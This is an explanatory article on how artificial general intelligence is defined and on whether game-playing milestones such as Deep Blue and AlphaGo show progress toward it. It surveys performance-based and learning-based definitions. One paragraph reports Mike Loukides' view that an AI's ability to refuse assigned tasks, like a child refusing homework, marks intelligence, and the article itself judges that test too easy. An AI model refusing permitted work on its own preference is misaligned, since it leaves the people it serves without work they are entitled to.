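# Definitions of artificial general intelligence and the dispute over game-playing milestones

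## What is general intelligence in a machine, and why were games used to look for it?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is machine intelligence that is broad rather than confined to one task. Researchers roughly agree on that, but they disagree about how broad it must be, how well it must perform each task, and whether a wide range of skills is the right requirement. Since the 1950s, many researchers have looked for signs of general intelligence in games, and programs now beat the best human players at chess, Go and many others. People who accept these results still disagree about whether any of them was a step towards AGI.

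### Narrow and general

A strong chess program can beat any living person at chess, but it can't do anything else. It is an example of narrow AI, meaning a system that engineers build or train to do one task or a small family of tasks. A person who plays chess much worse can also learn cooking and law without anyone redesigning their brain. This is why people are the usual model for general intelligence.

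General intelligence can mean having many skills or being able to learn new ones. People usually have both abilities, so ordinary speech has not had to distinguish them. But a program might have ten thousand skills that its makers built in and no way to learn another. Much of the argument over definitions is about which of the two abilities should be called general intelligence.

The breadth of a system's abilities is also separate from its level of skill. In *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, a September 2026 article for Scientific American, Musser describes the pocket calculator as superhuman but narrow, and the first large language models (programs that learn to predict the next word of a text) as general but barely articulate. Human generality also has limits. Some people play chess well and tennis badly, and few if any are equally good at everything. Generality is therefore a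 matter of degree, which already makes it awkward to name a day on which a machine becomes general.

### Where the term came from

The earliest reported use of the phrase "artificial general intelligence" is in *Nanotechnology and International Security* (Gubrud, 1997), which warned that this technology and molecular manufacturing could each set off an unstable arms race. Mark Gubrud, then at the University of Maryland, meant systems that roughly matched or exceeded the human brain in complexity and speed, and that could acquire general knowledge and reason with it. They could stand in for a human mind at nearly any stage of industrial or military work, from managing a mine to planning a battle. He added that they need not copy the brain or be conscious, because what mattered to him was that they could replace people.

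The phrase did not catch on, and a few years later other people came up with it again. Around 2002 the AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a collection of chapters on ambitious AI projects, under the working title "Real AI". Goertzel recalls in *Who coined the term “AGI”?* that he found this title too controversial and emailed friends for alternatives. Shane Legg, a former employee of his who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel did not love it but liked the other options less. One of them, "strong AI", would have implied that existing systems were "weak", which seemed needlessly insulting to their makers. Philosophers also already used that phrase for a claim about whether machines have minds. Goertzel learned of Gubrud's paper only some years later.

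In *Artificial general intelligence*, Goertzel and Pennachin (2007) presented the term as a name for work that had lacked one (Goertzel's own account dates the book to 2005). They distinguished this work from ordinary AI research by its aim of engineering general intelligence in the short term. Their own definition concerns learning more than performance. The name also had a social use. Goertzel told Muehlhauser (2013), in *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field*, that when he helped to organise a first workshop in 2006, he found many researchers who kept quiet about their AGI projects for fear of harming their reputations. A regular conference followed in 2008. Goertzel wanted it to be neutral between approaches, so the community that spread the term agreed on a loosely described goal and deliberately left open how to reach it.

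### Why researchers turned to games

Researchers were designing programs to play games long before the term AGI existed. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, presented a design for a chess program in 1949. Alan Turing had a chess program by 1950, but the computer available to him could not run it, so he carried out the instructions by hand, taking about half an hour per move.

Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon expressed the hope behind this work most plainly in their 1958 paper *Chess Playing Programs and the Problem of Complexity*. They wrote that anyone who devised a successful chess machine would seem to have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". The Chessprogramming wiki's *Allen Newell* dates their own chess program, NSS, to the same year. They hedged the claim with "seem", but the idea was a natural one, because in 1958 only people played chess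 well, and those who did had generally studied for years.

Chess was also convenient to study. In 1965, the Soviet mathematician Aleksandr Kronrod called it the *Drosophila* of artificial intelligence, after the fruit fly that geneticists study because it breeds quickly. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026), a textbook on game-playing programs, explains that biologists study the fly to learn about heredity in general, and AI researchers studied chess to learn about intelligence in general. The rules of a game define which actions are possible and when play ends, unlike activities such as cooking a meal or falling in love. A game also has a winner, so researchers can measure progress by having programs play each other or people. In chess, both people and programs can have Elo ratings, which are based on their results against one another and range from about 800 for a beginner to about 2,400 for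 a professional.

Speed and convenience were at least as important a reason to use games. In *AI Researchers, Video Games Are Your Friends!*, Togelius (2016) recalls starting his doctorate intending to evolve software for robots that would learn from their mistakes. Each robot would have had to attempt each task thousands of times, at perhaps a few minutes per attempt, while its batteries ran down and its motors warmed up and changed its behaviour. A simple experiment would have taken days. A computer can simulate millions of board-game moves in a second without any risk of breaking equipment.

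### Some terms

A *benchmark* is a fixed, scored task that researchers use to compare systems. Games make good benchmarks in that their scores are not open to dispute, but a rising score does not necessarily mean better AI. Togelius gives the example of a car-racing competition in which the early winners used neural networks, trained by an evolutionary method, to keep the car on the track. In later years the driving improved, but most of the best entries steered by simple hand-written rules and used learning only to memorise the shape of the track.

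*Tree search* is the older of the two main ways to make a program play a game. The program lists its legal moves, then the opponent's replies to each, then its own replies to those, and so on, building a branching tree of possible futures. At some depth it stops and gives each position a numerical score (in chess, a crude score might count the pieces on each side). It then works backwards, assuming that each player picks their own best move, and makes the move with the best guaranteed outcome. The size of the tree limits this method. A typical chess position allows about 35 moves, so looking ahead two moves for each side means about 1.5 million sequences. In Go, where a typical position allows about 250 moves, the same look-ahead means nearly 4 billion.

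*Reinforcement learning* is training by trial and error. The program acts, receives a numerical reward (in a game, perhaps +1 for a win and −1 for a loss), and adjusts itself to favor actions that tended to bring more reward. In *self-play*, the program plays against copies or earlier versions of itself, so it always has an opponent of about its own strength and never runs out of practice games. Arthur Samuel of IBM did something similar with draughts in the 1950s. The strongest Go programs combine learning with search.

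*Transfer* is the use of what a system learned on one task to do or learn another. A chess player who takes up draughts already has the habit of considering what the opponent will do next. Chess and draughts programs are closely related in design, as Plaat notes, and many techniques work in both. But programmers carried those techniques from one game to the other, and a chess program does not get better at draughts by playing more chess.

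### The milestones

The table lists the best-known game milestones, meaning publicised results in which a program matched or beat strong human players.

| Game | Year | System | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backgammon | 1992 | TD-Gammon | Played at about the level of the best humans |
| Draughts | 1994 | Chinook | Took the world title after the champion, Marion Tinsley, withdrew through illness |
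| Chess | 1997 | Deep Blue | Beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, 3½–2½ |
| Go | 2016 | AlphaGo | Beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest professionals, 4–1 |
| Dota 2 | 2019 | OpenAI Five | Beat the reigning world champions, the team OG, 2–0 |
| StarCraft II | 2019 | AlphaStar | Reached Grandmaster, the top league of the online ladder |

The last two are video games in which players act at the same time and see only part of the map. In these ways, playing them is more like making everyday decisions than playing a board game is.

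### The disputed inference

Many reactions to these results, among the public and sometimes among researchers, rest on an argument that people seldom write out in full:

1. People need general intelligence to play this game well.
2. A machine now plays it well.
3. So the machine has general intelligence, or is near to having it.

Step 1 is about people but the conclusion is about a machine, so the argument also needs the premise that anything that plays the game well must do so by means of general intelligence. Plaat thinks we assume this without noticing. When a device does something that a person would have to be very clever to do, we assume that the device is clever and will do well at other things, because a person would. Togelius thinks chess refuted the premise. Relatively simple programs beat every human player, so playing chess well cannot require general intelligence. He adds that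 board games, in which a few pieces move in turn on a grid by exact rules, exercise a very narrow range of human thinking.

That disposes of the argument as a proof. A result could still be evidence, even strong evidence, without proving anything, and here a piece of elementary probability helps. A result supports a claim only so far as the result is likelier if the claim is true than if it is false. The rule for revising a belief is

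odds after the result = odds before it × (chance of the result if the claim is true ÷ chance of the result if the claim is false).

The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. If it is 1, the result changes nothing, however impressive it was to watch.

Suppose two readers, one in 1958 and one in 1998, both start with odds of 1 to 99 that a particular machine has general intelligence. (All the numbers here are invented.) The 1958 reader might give a general machine a one-in-two chance of beating the world chess champion and a narrow machine only one in a hundred. A win would then be 50 times as likely from a general machine, so it would raise the odds to 50 to 99, or a probability of about one in three. The 1998 reader has seen a narrow machine beat the champion, and might well give a narrow machine with enough chess engineering the same one-in-two chance as a general one. A win would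 then leave the odds at 1 to 99. Both readers reason correctly, but they hold different beliefs about what narrow machines can do.

The ratio could even fall below 1. Nearly everyone with general intelligence would lose to Kasparov, so a machine of ordinary human breadth and level would probably lose too, while a program built only to play chess might well win. On those assumptions, a decisive victory is slight evidence that the machine is narrow. The exact rules and unarguable scores that attracted researchers to games also help narrow systems in particular.

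None of this settles the weaker half of step 3, that the machine is *near* to general intelligence, which has its own likelihood ratio. Samuel's draughts program was narrow, but the kind of learning it used turned out to work in many other places, so it would have been reasonable in the 1950s to see the program as a hopeful sign for the method. To judge a milestone this way, one has to know things the score doesn't show: how much the program's makers told it about the game, how much it learned, and what it would take to apply the same method to something else.

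The likelihood ratio also bears on the common complaint that sceptics drop a test once a machine passes it. Musser observes that the field used to redraw the boundary between machine and human after each advance, including chess and Go, to keep the two apart. Some of that may have been special pleading. But a person who expected chess to need general intelligence, and then saw a narrow program win, had good reason to stop treating chess as a test. The complaint is fairer against someone who names a test and drops it after a machine passes, without having learned anything about how a narrow system could have passed.

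## How is AGI defined by what a system can do?

A performance-based definition of AGI names a set of tasks and the standard a system must reach on them, regardless of how the system got its skills. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) sort the best-known definitions partly by the scope of the tasks: anything at all, anything people can do, or only the important tasks in either group. Most of these definitions include either so many tasks that it is hard to test a system on them, or so few that the system hardly deserves to be called "general".

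### Work that people are paid for

OpenAI's 2018 charter defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". In *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) see it as a strength that this definition concerns what a system achieves, not how it does so, and that economic value offers a possible way to measure this.

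However, "most" could refer to occupations, hours or pay. Suppose machines outperform people in every office job but no manual job, and office jobs account for 45% of hours worked and 60% of wages (invented figures). The machines would then be AGI if "most" refers to pay, but not if it refers to hours. It is also unclear whether "work" includes physical work. Morris and colleagues guess that it doesn't, because OpenAI closed its robotics division in 2021.

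The set of valuable tasks also changes over time. Companies once paid people to do arithmetic, but that stopped being a job when machines could do it for almost nothing. Judging a machine against current jobs therefore leaves out work that machines have already taken over. New kinds of work also keep appearing, which is why Goldfeder and colleagues think nobody could properly assess a system against the set of valuable tasks.

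Morris and colleagues add two objections to defining AGI by economic value. Some parts of intelligence, such as emotional intelligence, may have no clear price, though pay can reflect them indirectly, as when a tactful manager earns more. And a system produces economic value only when someone uses it, so a law against machine doctors could keep a system from counting as AGI no matter how good it was at medicine. They would rather define AGI by what a system could do if people let it.

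Profit is an even worse measure. OpenAI and Microsoft have reportedly treated $100 billion in profit as a mark of AGI. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) object in *A Definition of AGI* that the iPhone has earned billions without being generally intelligent. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) use a softer economic definition, in which AGI does most economically valuable work at or above human level. They emphasise measurable performance instead of autonomy.

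The AI researcher Nils Nilsson proposed a broader standard in 2005. He wrote that systems with true human-level intelligence "should be able to perform the tasks for which humans get paid". His *employment test* measures progress as the fraction of human jobs that machines can do acceptably. A machine that did every job about as well as an ordinary employee would pass this test but fail OpenAI's, since it wouldn't outperform people. OpenAI's definition would count a machine as AGI if it beat everyone at two thirds of jobs and was useless at the rest, though it would score only two thirds on Nilsson's test.

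Taken literally, the employment test doesn't require a single general system. Ten thousand separate programs, each built for one occupation, could pass it together. To avoid this, Nilsson argued for building systems that people could teach to do any of those jobs. But the fraction of jobs done doesn't measure whether a system can learn them.

### Any cognitive task a person can do

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, defines AGI as a system that can do "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do", whether or not people are paid to do it. Shane Legg's definition is similar, but refers to tasks people can *typically* do. "Cognitive" excludes physical tasks, so a system wouldn't need a body.

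The word "typically" in Legg's definition lowers the standard considerably. A typical adult can follow the plot of a film, plan a journey and learn the rules of a new card game, but only some people can prove Fermat's Last Theorem or compose symphonies. A system could match the typical adult and still fall far short of what humans can do collectively, a standard no individual person would meet. Morris and colleagues complain that Legg's definition leaves open which tasks and which people it refers to.

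One remedy is to name the tasks. Gary Marcus, a psychologist and critic of current AI, has proposed five: understanding a film, understanding a novel, cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, writing a bug-free program of 10,000 lines, and turning mathematical proofs written in ordinary language into symbolic form. Morris and colleagues like having a concrete test but point out that, although failing some of the five may show that a system isn't AGI, passing them all might only show that its makers had worked on those tasks.

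### A score over every computable environment

In 2007 Legg and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed a measure that makes no reference to people. Informally, they took intelligence to be an agent's ability to "achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Their formula for *universal intelligence* makes this exact:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E.

- π is the agent, or more exactly the rule by which it chooses each action from everything it has observed so far.
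- μ is an environment, which takes in the agent's actions and returns observations and rewards. E is the set of all environments that a computer could in principle simulate.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in μ, on a scale from 0 to 1.
- K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that produces μ. This is its *Kolmogorov complexity*.
- Υ (upsilon) is the agent's score.

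The factor 2^(−K(μ)) is a weight that halves with each extra bit needed to describe the environment, so simple environments count for more than complicated ones. The weights add up to no more than 1, which keeps the score finite even though there are infinitely many environments.

One perfect game therefore adds very little. If the shortest program for chess against a particular opponent were 1,000 bits long (again an invented figure), a perfect player's full reward of 1 would be multiplied by 2^(−1000), which is a decimal point followed by about 300 zeros before the first nonzero digit. Earning 0.01 more reward in a single environment with a 10-bit description would add far more, about 0.00001. Cooking and law have even smaller weights than chess because they take longer to describe. Complicated environments affect the score only because there are so many of them, and an agent can score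 highly only by doing well in an enormous number of environments.

Nobody can calculate the score. Finding K(μ) requires showing that no shorter program produces the same environment. Some shorter programs run forever without producing anything, and Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can identify all the programs that never stop. So the length of the shortest known program for μ gives only an upper limit on K(μ). Hutter's AIXI, the agent that would get the best possible score, is also uncomputable. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) treats it as a theoretical benchmark that nobody could build.

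The measure has another weakness, even for someone content with rough estimates, because the length of a program depends on the programming language. A language with chess as a built-in command would give chess a very short description and so a large weight. Although Legg and Hutter removed humans from the definition, someone still has to choose the language. Changing it can alter K by no more than a fixed number of bits, but K is in an exponent, so a difference of 100 bits multiplies or divides a weight by about 10^30.

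### Levels of performance, and breadth

Morris, Legg and colleagues at Google DeepMind wanted a definition that people could apply to real systems. They proposed a grid that rates systems by performance and generality. Systems that aren't AI, such as calculator software, are at level 0. The examples below are theirs, from 2023.

| Level | Standard | Narrow systems | General systems |
|---|---|---|---|
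| 1, Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2 |
| 2, Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None yet |
| 3, Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | None yet |
| 4, Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None yet |
| 5, Superhuman | Better than every person | AlphaZero, Stockfish | None yet |

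From level 2 upwards, the percentiles refer to adults who have the skill in question. For example, a system's Finnish would be compared with that of Finnish speakers, because most adults in the world speak none. A general system's level is the highest standard it reaches on most tasks, though it may do much better on some. The language models of 2023 could write short essays competently but were unreliable at mathematics and facts, so they stayed at level 1.

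The champion game programs are all in the table's narrow column, near the bottom, where performance is highest. To move to the general column, a system needs a wide range of non-physical abilities, including *metacognitive* ones such as learning a new skill and knowing when to ask for help. Morris and colleagues require metacognitive abilities because developers cannot prepare a system for every possible use in advance. Their performance-based definition therefore counts learning as one of the things a system must be able to do.

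Morris and colleagues also use the grid to compare other definitions, placing Legg's at about level 2 and OpenAI's at about level 4. They treat autonomy separately, on a scale that runs from AI as a tool to AI as an independent agent, because people might build a very capable system and choose to keep it under close control. OpenAI's charter, by contrast, includes autonomy in its definition.

The framework's main gap is the lack of a test. Morris and colleagues don't specify the tasks or what share of them a system must pass, though they expect the share to be very high but below 100%, since no person can do everything either. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) adds that nobody has set up a procedure for revising the levels or choosing the benchmarks, and that both remain tied to the laboratory that wrote the framework.

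Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object to having only two columns. Generality comes in degrees, they argue, and a yes-or-no label says too little about what a system is likely to do to the world. Their own scale has six steps:

- G.0: no task in any domain
- G.1: one task, such as a single game
- G.2: a closely related set of tasks, such as board games
- G.3: several domains that need different abilities, such as language and logic
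- G.4: most domains of human cognitive work
- G.5: all of them

AlphaGo is at G.1, a Waymo self-driving car at G.2 and the 2022 version of ChatGPT at G.3. The scale separates AlphaGo from the car, though the grid would put both in the same column. AlphaZero is harder to place. Its training method produced strong players of chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, but each trained network played only one of them. Its place at G.1 or G.2 depends on whether "the system" means the finished program or the method that made it.

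### Ten domains from human intelligence testing

Hendrycks and colleagues provide the list of tasks that the grid lacks. They define AGI as a system whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a single well-educated adult, and they explicitly reject the combined knowledge of all such adults as the standard.

The list comes from Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a model of human abilities that psychologists built by studying which test results tend to go together. Hendrycks and colleagues adapt it into ten domains worth 10% each. Examples range from stating the net force on an object moving at constant speed to repeating a rhythm or drawing circles quickly with a mouse. There is no fixed set of questions. Anyone can grade a system by hand using the best tests available, so two graders may reach different scores. These are the results for two of OpenAI's language models,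 in percentage points:

| Domain (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
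| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

A third of the 30-point rise comes from sight and hearing, where GPT-4 scored zero. Neither model could store new experiences for the long term, which Hendrycks and colleagues compare to amnesia. They warn that a system could score 90% overall with a zero in that domain and still be badly impaired, and they recommend publishing all ten domain scores along with the total.

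Systems with the same average score can have different weaknesses. In an invented example, System A scores 90% in nine domains and 10% in memory storage, System B scores 90% in nine domains and 10% in auditory processing, and System C scores 82% in all ten. All three average 82%, but A would struggle to learn a job over several weeks, B would have trouble with a phone call, and C would have no particular weakness.

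Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposes to penalise unevenness by using a family of averages:

M_p = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + s₁₀^p) ÷ 10)^(1/p).

Each s is a domain score. M_p is the ordinary average at p = 1, the geometric mean at p = 0 and the harmonic mean at p = −1. As p falls, weak domains lower the result more. The harmonic mean is still 82% for system C but only 50% for A and B. Fourati's measure averages M_p over p from −1 to 1. By this measure, GPT-4 drops from 27% to 7%, and GPT-5 drops from 58% (the figure in Fourati's version of the scores) to 24%.

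This separates C from the other two, but A and B still get identical scores because the formula ignores which domain is weak. Many deaf people are as intelligent as anyone else, so a zero for hearing should presumably lower a system's score less than a zero for memory. A single zero would also reduce the geometric mean to zero, so Fourati replaces it with a tiny positive number, which gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16%. Counting its memory storage as 1% instead of almost zero would raise that to about 39%, so the exact figure is not very informative, though the general point about averages stands.

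GPT-5 dates from 2025, so its 57% score doesn't describe current systems. In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues' project website still listed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) relies on the same published scores. It also counts six physical or sensory abilities, including smell and touch, from a standard list of human abilities that are missing from the ten domains.

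*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), another framework from Google DeepMind, replaces the single score with a profile of ten faculties, including attention, learning and social cognition. The researchers propose giving the same tasks to AI systems and to a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. A system's profile would show what percentage of those adults it outperforms in each faculty. The team has so far published only hypothetical profiles, partly because good tests of attention, learning and social cognition don't yet exist.

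The two teams disagree about whether a model should be tested with its tools. Hendrycks and colleagues think that when a model searches the web to make up for poor recall, the search hides a weakness. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including its built-in tools, because that is what people use. They accept the awkward consequence that a model's measured intelligence then depends on its *harness*, the software around it, as if a person became more intelligent when handed a calculator.

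### Are people a sensible yardstick?

Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, argues that no single-sentence definition of AGI picks out a definite property. "Human-level" fails because people differ in education, culture and access to tools, and nobody has specified the tasks or resources for the comparison. "Able to solve any problem" includes problems that no program can solve, such as deciding whether any given program will ever stop. If those are excluded, the definition depends entirely on which problems remain. "Able to learn anything" conflicts with the *no free lunch* results, which show that all learning methods perform equally well on average when every possible problem is given equal weight. Majumdar concludes that a claim to have built AGI has no definite meaning until someone states the tasks, how often each occurs, the measure of success and the budget.

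This argument is good against slogans but weaker against the longer frameworks. Burnell and colleagues say which people they would test and would give them the same tasks, instructions and tools as the machine. Their result would be relative to those choices, as Majumdar requires, but it could still be informative. Examiners can test a person's fitness to drive even though it is relative to the roads and the traffic.

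Majumdar also argues that arbitrarily small changes in the mix of tasks can make a system lose its AGI status. How serious this is depends on what "small" means. If an examiner replaces 1% of the tasks with ones that the system fails, its success rate falls by at most one percentage point, which matters only if the system had barely passed. If the examiner instead rewords every task slightly, the success rate could fall to zero. This is a real risk for systems trained on questions resembling the test, and Hendrycks and colleagues recommend rephrasing questions to check for it.

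Goldfeder and colleagues, who include the AI pioneer Yann LeCun, make the more basic objection that people aren't general in the first place. Evolution fitted us for a limited range of tasks, such as walking and recognising objects, which we find easy although they are hard to program. Outside that range we do badly without noticing. Their example is Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the best chess player in history. Ordinary computers play much better than he does, and writing a program to beat him is no longer particularly difficult. On their view, he is good at chess only by human standards, and humans are bad at chess. They therefore argue that a definition equating "general" with "human" contradicts itself.

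Hassabis and Elon Musk have replied that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. They say a brain could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real brains have little of any of these, and that people can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems. That is true, but it doesn't settle whether people are general in the ordinary, comparative sense. *Is “general intelligence” a meaningful concept?*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, accepts that people can't match the best chess programs, but compares the range of things people can do with that of Deep Blue, which couldn't play draughts or buy milk. People have also designed machines that let them fly faster than falcons and dive deeper than whales, although nothing in their ancestors' lives prepared them for either. The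 same page notes that there is no formal measure of this kind of generality.

Treating "general" as a comparative term seems to answer the charge that it is contradictory. A person can be tall compared with other people even though giraffes are taller, and "general" can work the same way if the comparison is explicit. Goldfeder and colleagues anticipate the objection that they are arguing over a word, and respond that words matter when a whole field uses them to name its goal. A field that aims to copy people may neglect useful tasks that people cannot do.

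They reject broader definitions for a different reason. A system with finite resources cannot be strong at everything computable, and they cite the no free lunch results in support. This is a problem for any definition that requires mastery of every problem. It is less of a problem for Legg and Hutter, because their formula gives a score without setting a pass mark. Their formula also gives more weight to simple environments, while the no free lunch results depend on counting all problems equally.

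Goldfeder and colleagues propose replacing AGI with *superhuman adaptable intelligence*, which can learn to exceed people at anything important that people do and can also do tasks that people cannot. They would measure it by how quickly a system adapts to new tasks, which they think is easier to assess than performance on an endless list of tasks. However, their definition still uses human performance as a bar, and someone has to decide which tasks are important. Measuring the speed of learning also requires a set of tasks for the system to learn.

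## What does it mean to define general intelligence as deciding what to learn?

In all the tests described so far, an examiner picks the tasks. In ordinary life, people usually decide for themselves what to learn. A child who gets bored with building blocks, for example, may go and investigate the cat instead. Some researchers and critics think a machine would also have to decide what to learn before it counted as generally intelligent, however many tasks it could do on request.

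### Four abilities

People usually have the following four abilities together, but a machine might have only some of them:

1. *Mastering a set task.* Someone else names the task, and the system does it well.
2. *Learning any set task.* Someone else still names the task, but neither the system nor its makers prepared for it.
3. *Learning efficiently.* The system needs little practice and little built-in knowledge of the task.
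4. *Choosing what to learn.* The system decides which tasks to work on, when to practise and where to get its information. This is self-directed learning.

Deep Blue mastered chess but couldn't learn another game. A different program might learn any game but need a million practice games each time. Choosing what to learn doesn't guarantee learning it well, since plenty of adults decide to take up the violin and then make very slow progress.

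OpenAI's charter and Nilsson's employment test require only the mastery of many set tasks. José Hernández-Orallo, who studies how to evaluate AI, paraphrased the AI pioneer John McCarthy's more demanding idea that machines should do tasks "they have never seen and have not been prepared for beforehand". Samothrakis, Soemers and Machlanski (2024), in *Games of Knightian Uncertainty as AGI testbeds*, use this definition to criticise programs that compete at playing many games. They argue that each program ends up suited to particular games but not able to adapt. Morris and colleagues also require the ability to learn, which they class as metacognitive. Legg and Hutter's score favours fast learners, because slow ones collect less reward while they learn. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, makes efficient learning the core of the definition.

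Choosing what to learn is a less common requirement. Goertzel and Pennachin come close to it in their 2007 book, where they expect AGI systems to have "a reasonable degree of self-understanding and autonomous self-control", and to learn to solve "problems that they didn't know about at the time of their creation". Solving unforeseen problems requires the ability to learn any set task. "Autonomous self-control" suggests something more, but they don't say how much. In the book's opening chapter, *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, they add that intelligence requires autonomous learning that builds on earlier skills. They also allow the system to learn from teachers, so a system that never chose what to learn might still qualify.

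Mike Loukides made the requirement explicit in 2022, after DeepMind released Gato, a single model that could perform about 600 tasks, including playing games, labeling images, chatting and controlling a robot. In O'Reilly's *Closer to AGI?*, he accepts that it's no longer fair to complain that AI can do only one thing, but objects that an AI can't choose what it wants to learn, or say "I don't want to play Go, I'd rather play Chess." He argues that we know children and dogs aren't automatons partly because they can disobey, and that a child's refusal to do homework is as important to intelligence as the ability to solve differential equations.

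Taken literally, this test is too easy. A programmer could quickly make a system print that sentence, and a system may fail to follow instructions simply because it is broken. A stated preference is more interesting if it lasts, affects what the system practises, and depends on the system's own situation, such as how much it still has to learn about each game.

### How to buy skill

Chollet begins his case for defining intelligence by learning with two ways a system can do well at one task without any general ability. One is to have the knowledge built in. An engineer works out how to do the task and writes the solution into a program, which then performs well because the engineer was intelligent. Chollet compares the program to the ink and paper on which someone has written a proof.

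The other way is to add data. A program could store situations from a video game in a table, each paired with a good move. In a new situation, it would find the most similar entry and copy the move. With enough entries, it could play any video game very well. The program learns in a sense, but more data only fills gaps in the table and doesn't improve how it handles situations unlike the stored ones.

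Anyone with unlimited knowledge or data can therefore produce as much skill as they like at a task they know about in advance. Skill at chess is better evidence of intelligence in a person, because nobody is born knowing chess and a strong player must have learned it using abilities that also work elsewhere. Chollet concludes that a task demonstrates intelligence only if it consists of acquiring skills across a broad range of tasks.

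The word "unlimited" matters because there are far too many chess positions to store in any real table, so a program that plays well in unfamiliar positions must be generalising to some extent. Chollet calls this *local generalisation*, the ability to handle new cases of a known task, and says that more data or built-in knowledge can raise a system's skill without enabling it to handle new kinds of task.

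His measure divides what a system achieves by what it had to work with. Leaving out some weights, each task contributes

skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience).

All the terms except skill refer to the shortest program that does the task well enough, which Chollet calls a solution.

- *Skill* is the system's average score on test situations after training.
- *Priors* are the fraction of the solution that the system already contains before training.
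- *Experience* is the amount of relevant new information that the system receives in training, relative to the length of the solution. Information counts again when a slow learner needs to see it again, so the total can exceed 1.
- *Generalisation difficulty* is the fraction of the solution that remains to be found, given both the system's initial contents and the shortest program that would have performed perfectly in training.

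In an invented example, two systems start with priors of 0.1 and reach a skill of 0.9 on a task with a generalisation difficulty of 0.5. The fast learner needs experience of 0.4, so the task adds 0.9 × 0.5 ÷ (0.1 + 0.4) = 0.9 to its score. The slow learner needs experience of 4.4, so the task adds 0.9 × 0.5 ÷ (0.1 + 4.4) = 0.1. Both would get the same mark in an exam, because they reach the same skill. If the simplest behaviour that worked in training is also good enough for the test, the generalisation difficulty is 0, and even perfect skill adds nothing to the score.

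Chollet's overall score averages these contributions over a chosen range of tasks, giving more weight to tasks the evaluator values more. He measures information by Kolmogorov complexity, so his score, like Legg and Hutter's, is impossible to calculate exactly. He offers the definition as a useful guide for research, not as the only correct one. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), written as a dialogue, accepts that efficient learning is a manifestation of intelligence but doubts that everything we mean by the word reduces to it.

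The choice of tasks also strongly affects the score. *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence in humans and machines* (2022) adopts Chollet's definition and infers that a more intelligent system must also be more general, because it can apply its intelligence to more skills. But a system that could learn card games extraordinarily quickly and nothing else would score very well if all the tasks were card games. Chollet avoids this by choosing the range of tasks that matter to people, a human decision that the formula takes as given.

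Chollet's formula leaves a system some room to choose what it practises, because the sequence of training situations can come either from a teacher or from the system's own active learning. A system that chooses its practice well is more likely to reach the required skill, which raises its score. However, the formula doesn't penalise wasted effort, because it counts only relevant information as experience. A system could spend a year on useless exercises and an hour on useful ones, and the year wouldn't lower its score. Chollet also says that he doesn't try to model why the system pursues its goal.

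Chollet gets closer to the question in a footnote about children. Someone who spent their first ten years learning only the simplest way to get as many sweets as possible would be badly prepared for later life. Children's education includes games and knowledge with no obvious present use, and he notes that curiosity often drives this learning. So an efficient learner may need to practise things before anyone sets them as tasks, which is a practical reason to care about what it chooses to learn.

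### Who chooses during ordinary training?

In standard reinforcement learning, people make most of the choices. The usual objective is to find the policy π that maximises

J(π) = E[r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + … + γᵀ r(s_T, a_T)].

- s is the state of the world at each step, and a is the action that the system takes.
- π, the *policy*, is the system's rule for choosing an action in each state.
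- r is the reward for taking that action in that state.
- γ is a number from 0 up to but not including 1, which makes later rewards count for less.
- T is the last step, and E means the average over anything that happens by chance.

Training changes the policy, π. People normally supply the reward, the discount, the length of the task, the possible actions and the world in which the system acts. For a chess program, they choose chess as the game and make a win worth +1. The program can find a strong new opening, but nothing in the objective lets it switch from chess to Go.

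A system that learns by acting has more influence over its data than one that learns by observation, because its actions determine what it sees next. A program that learns by self-play, for example, can produce millions of games that nobody picked out for it, but it can't change the task. When a system learns by observation, people usually choose both the task and the data. To train a language model, they collect the text and decide that the model will predict the next word.

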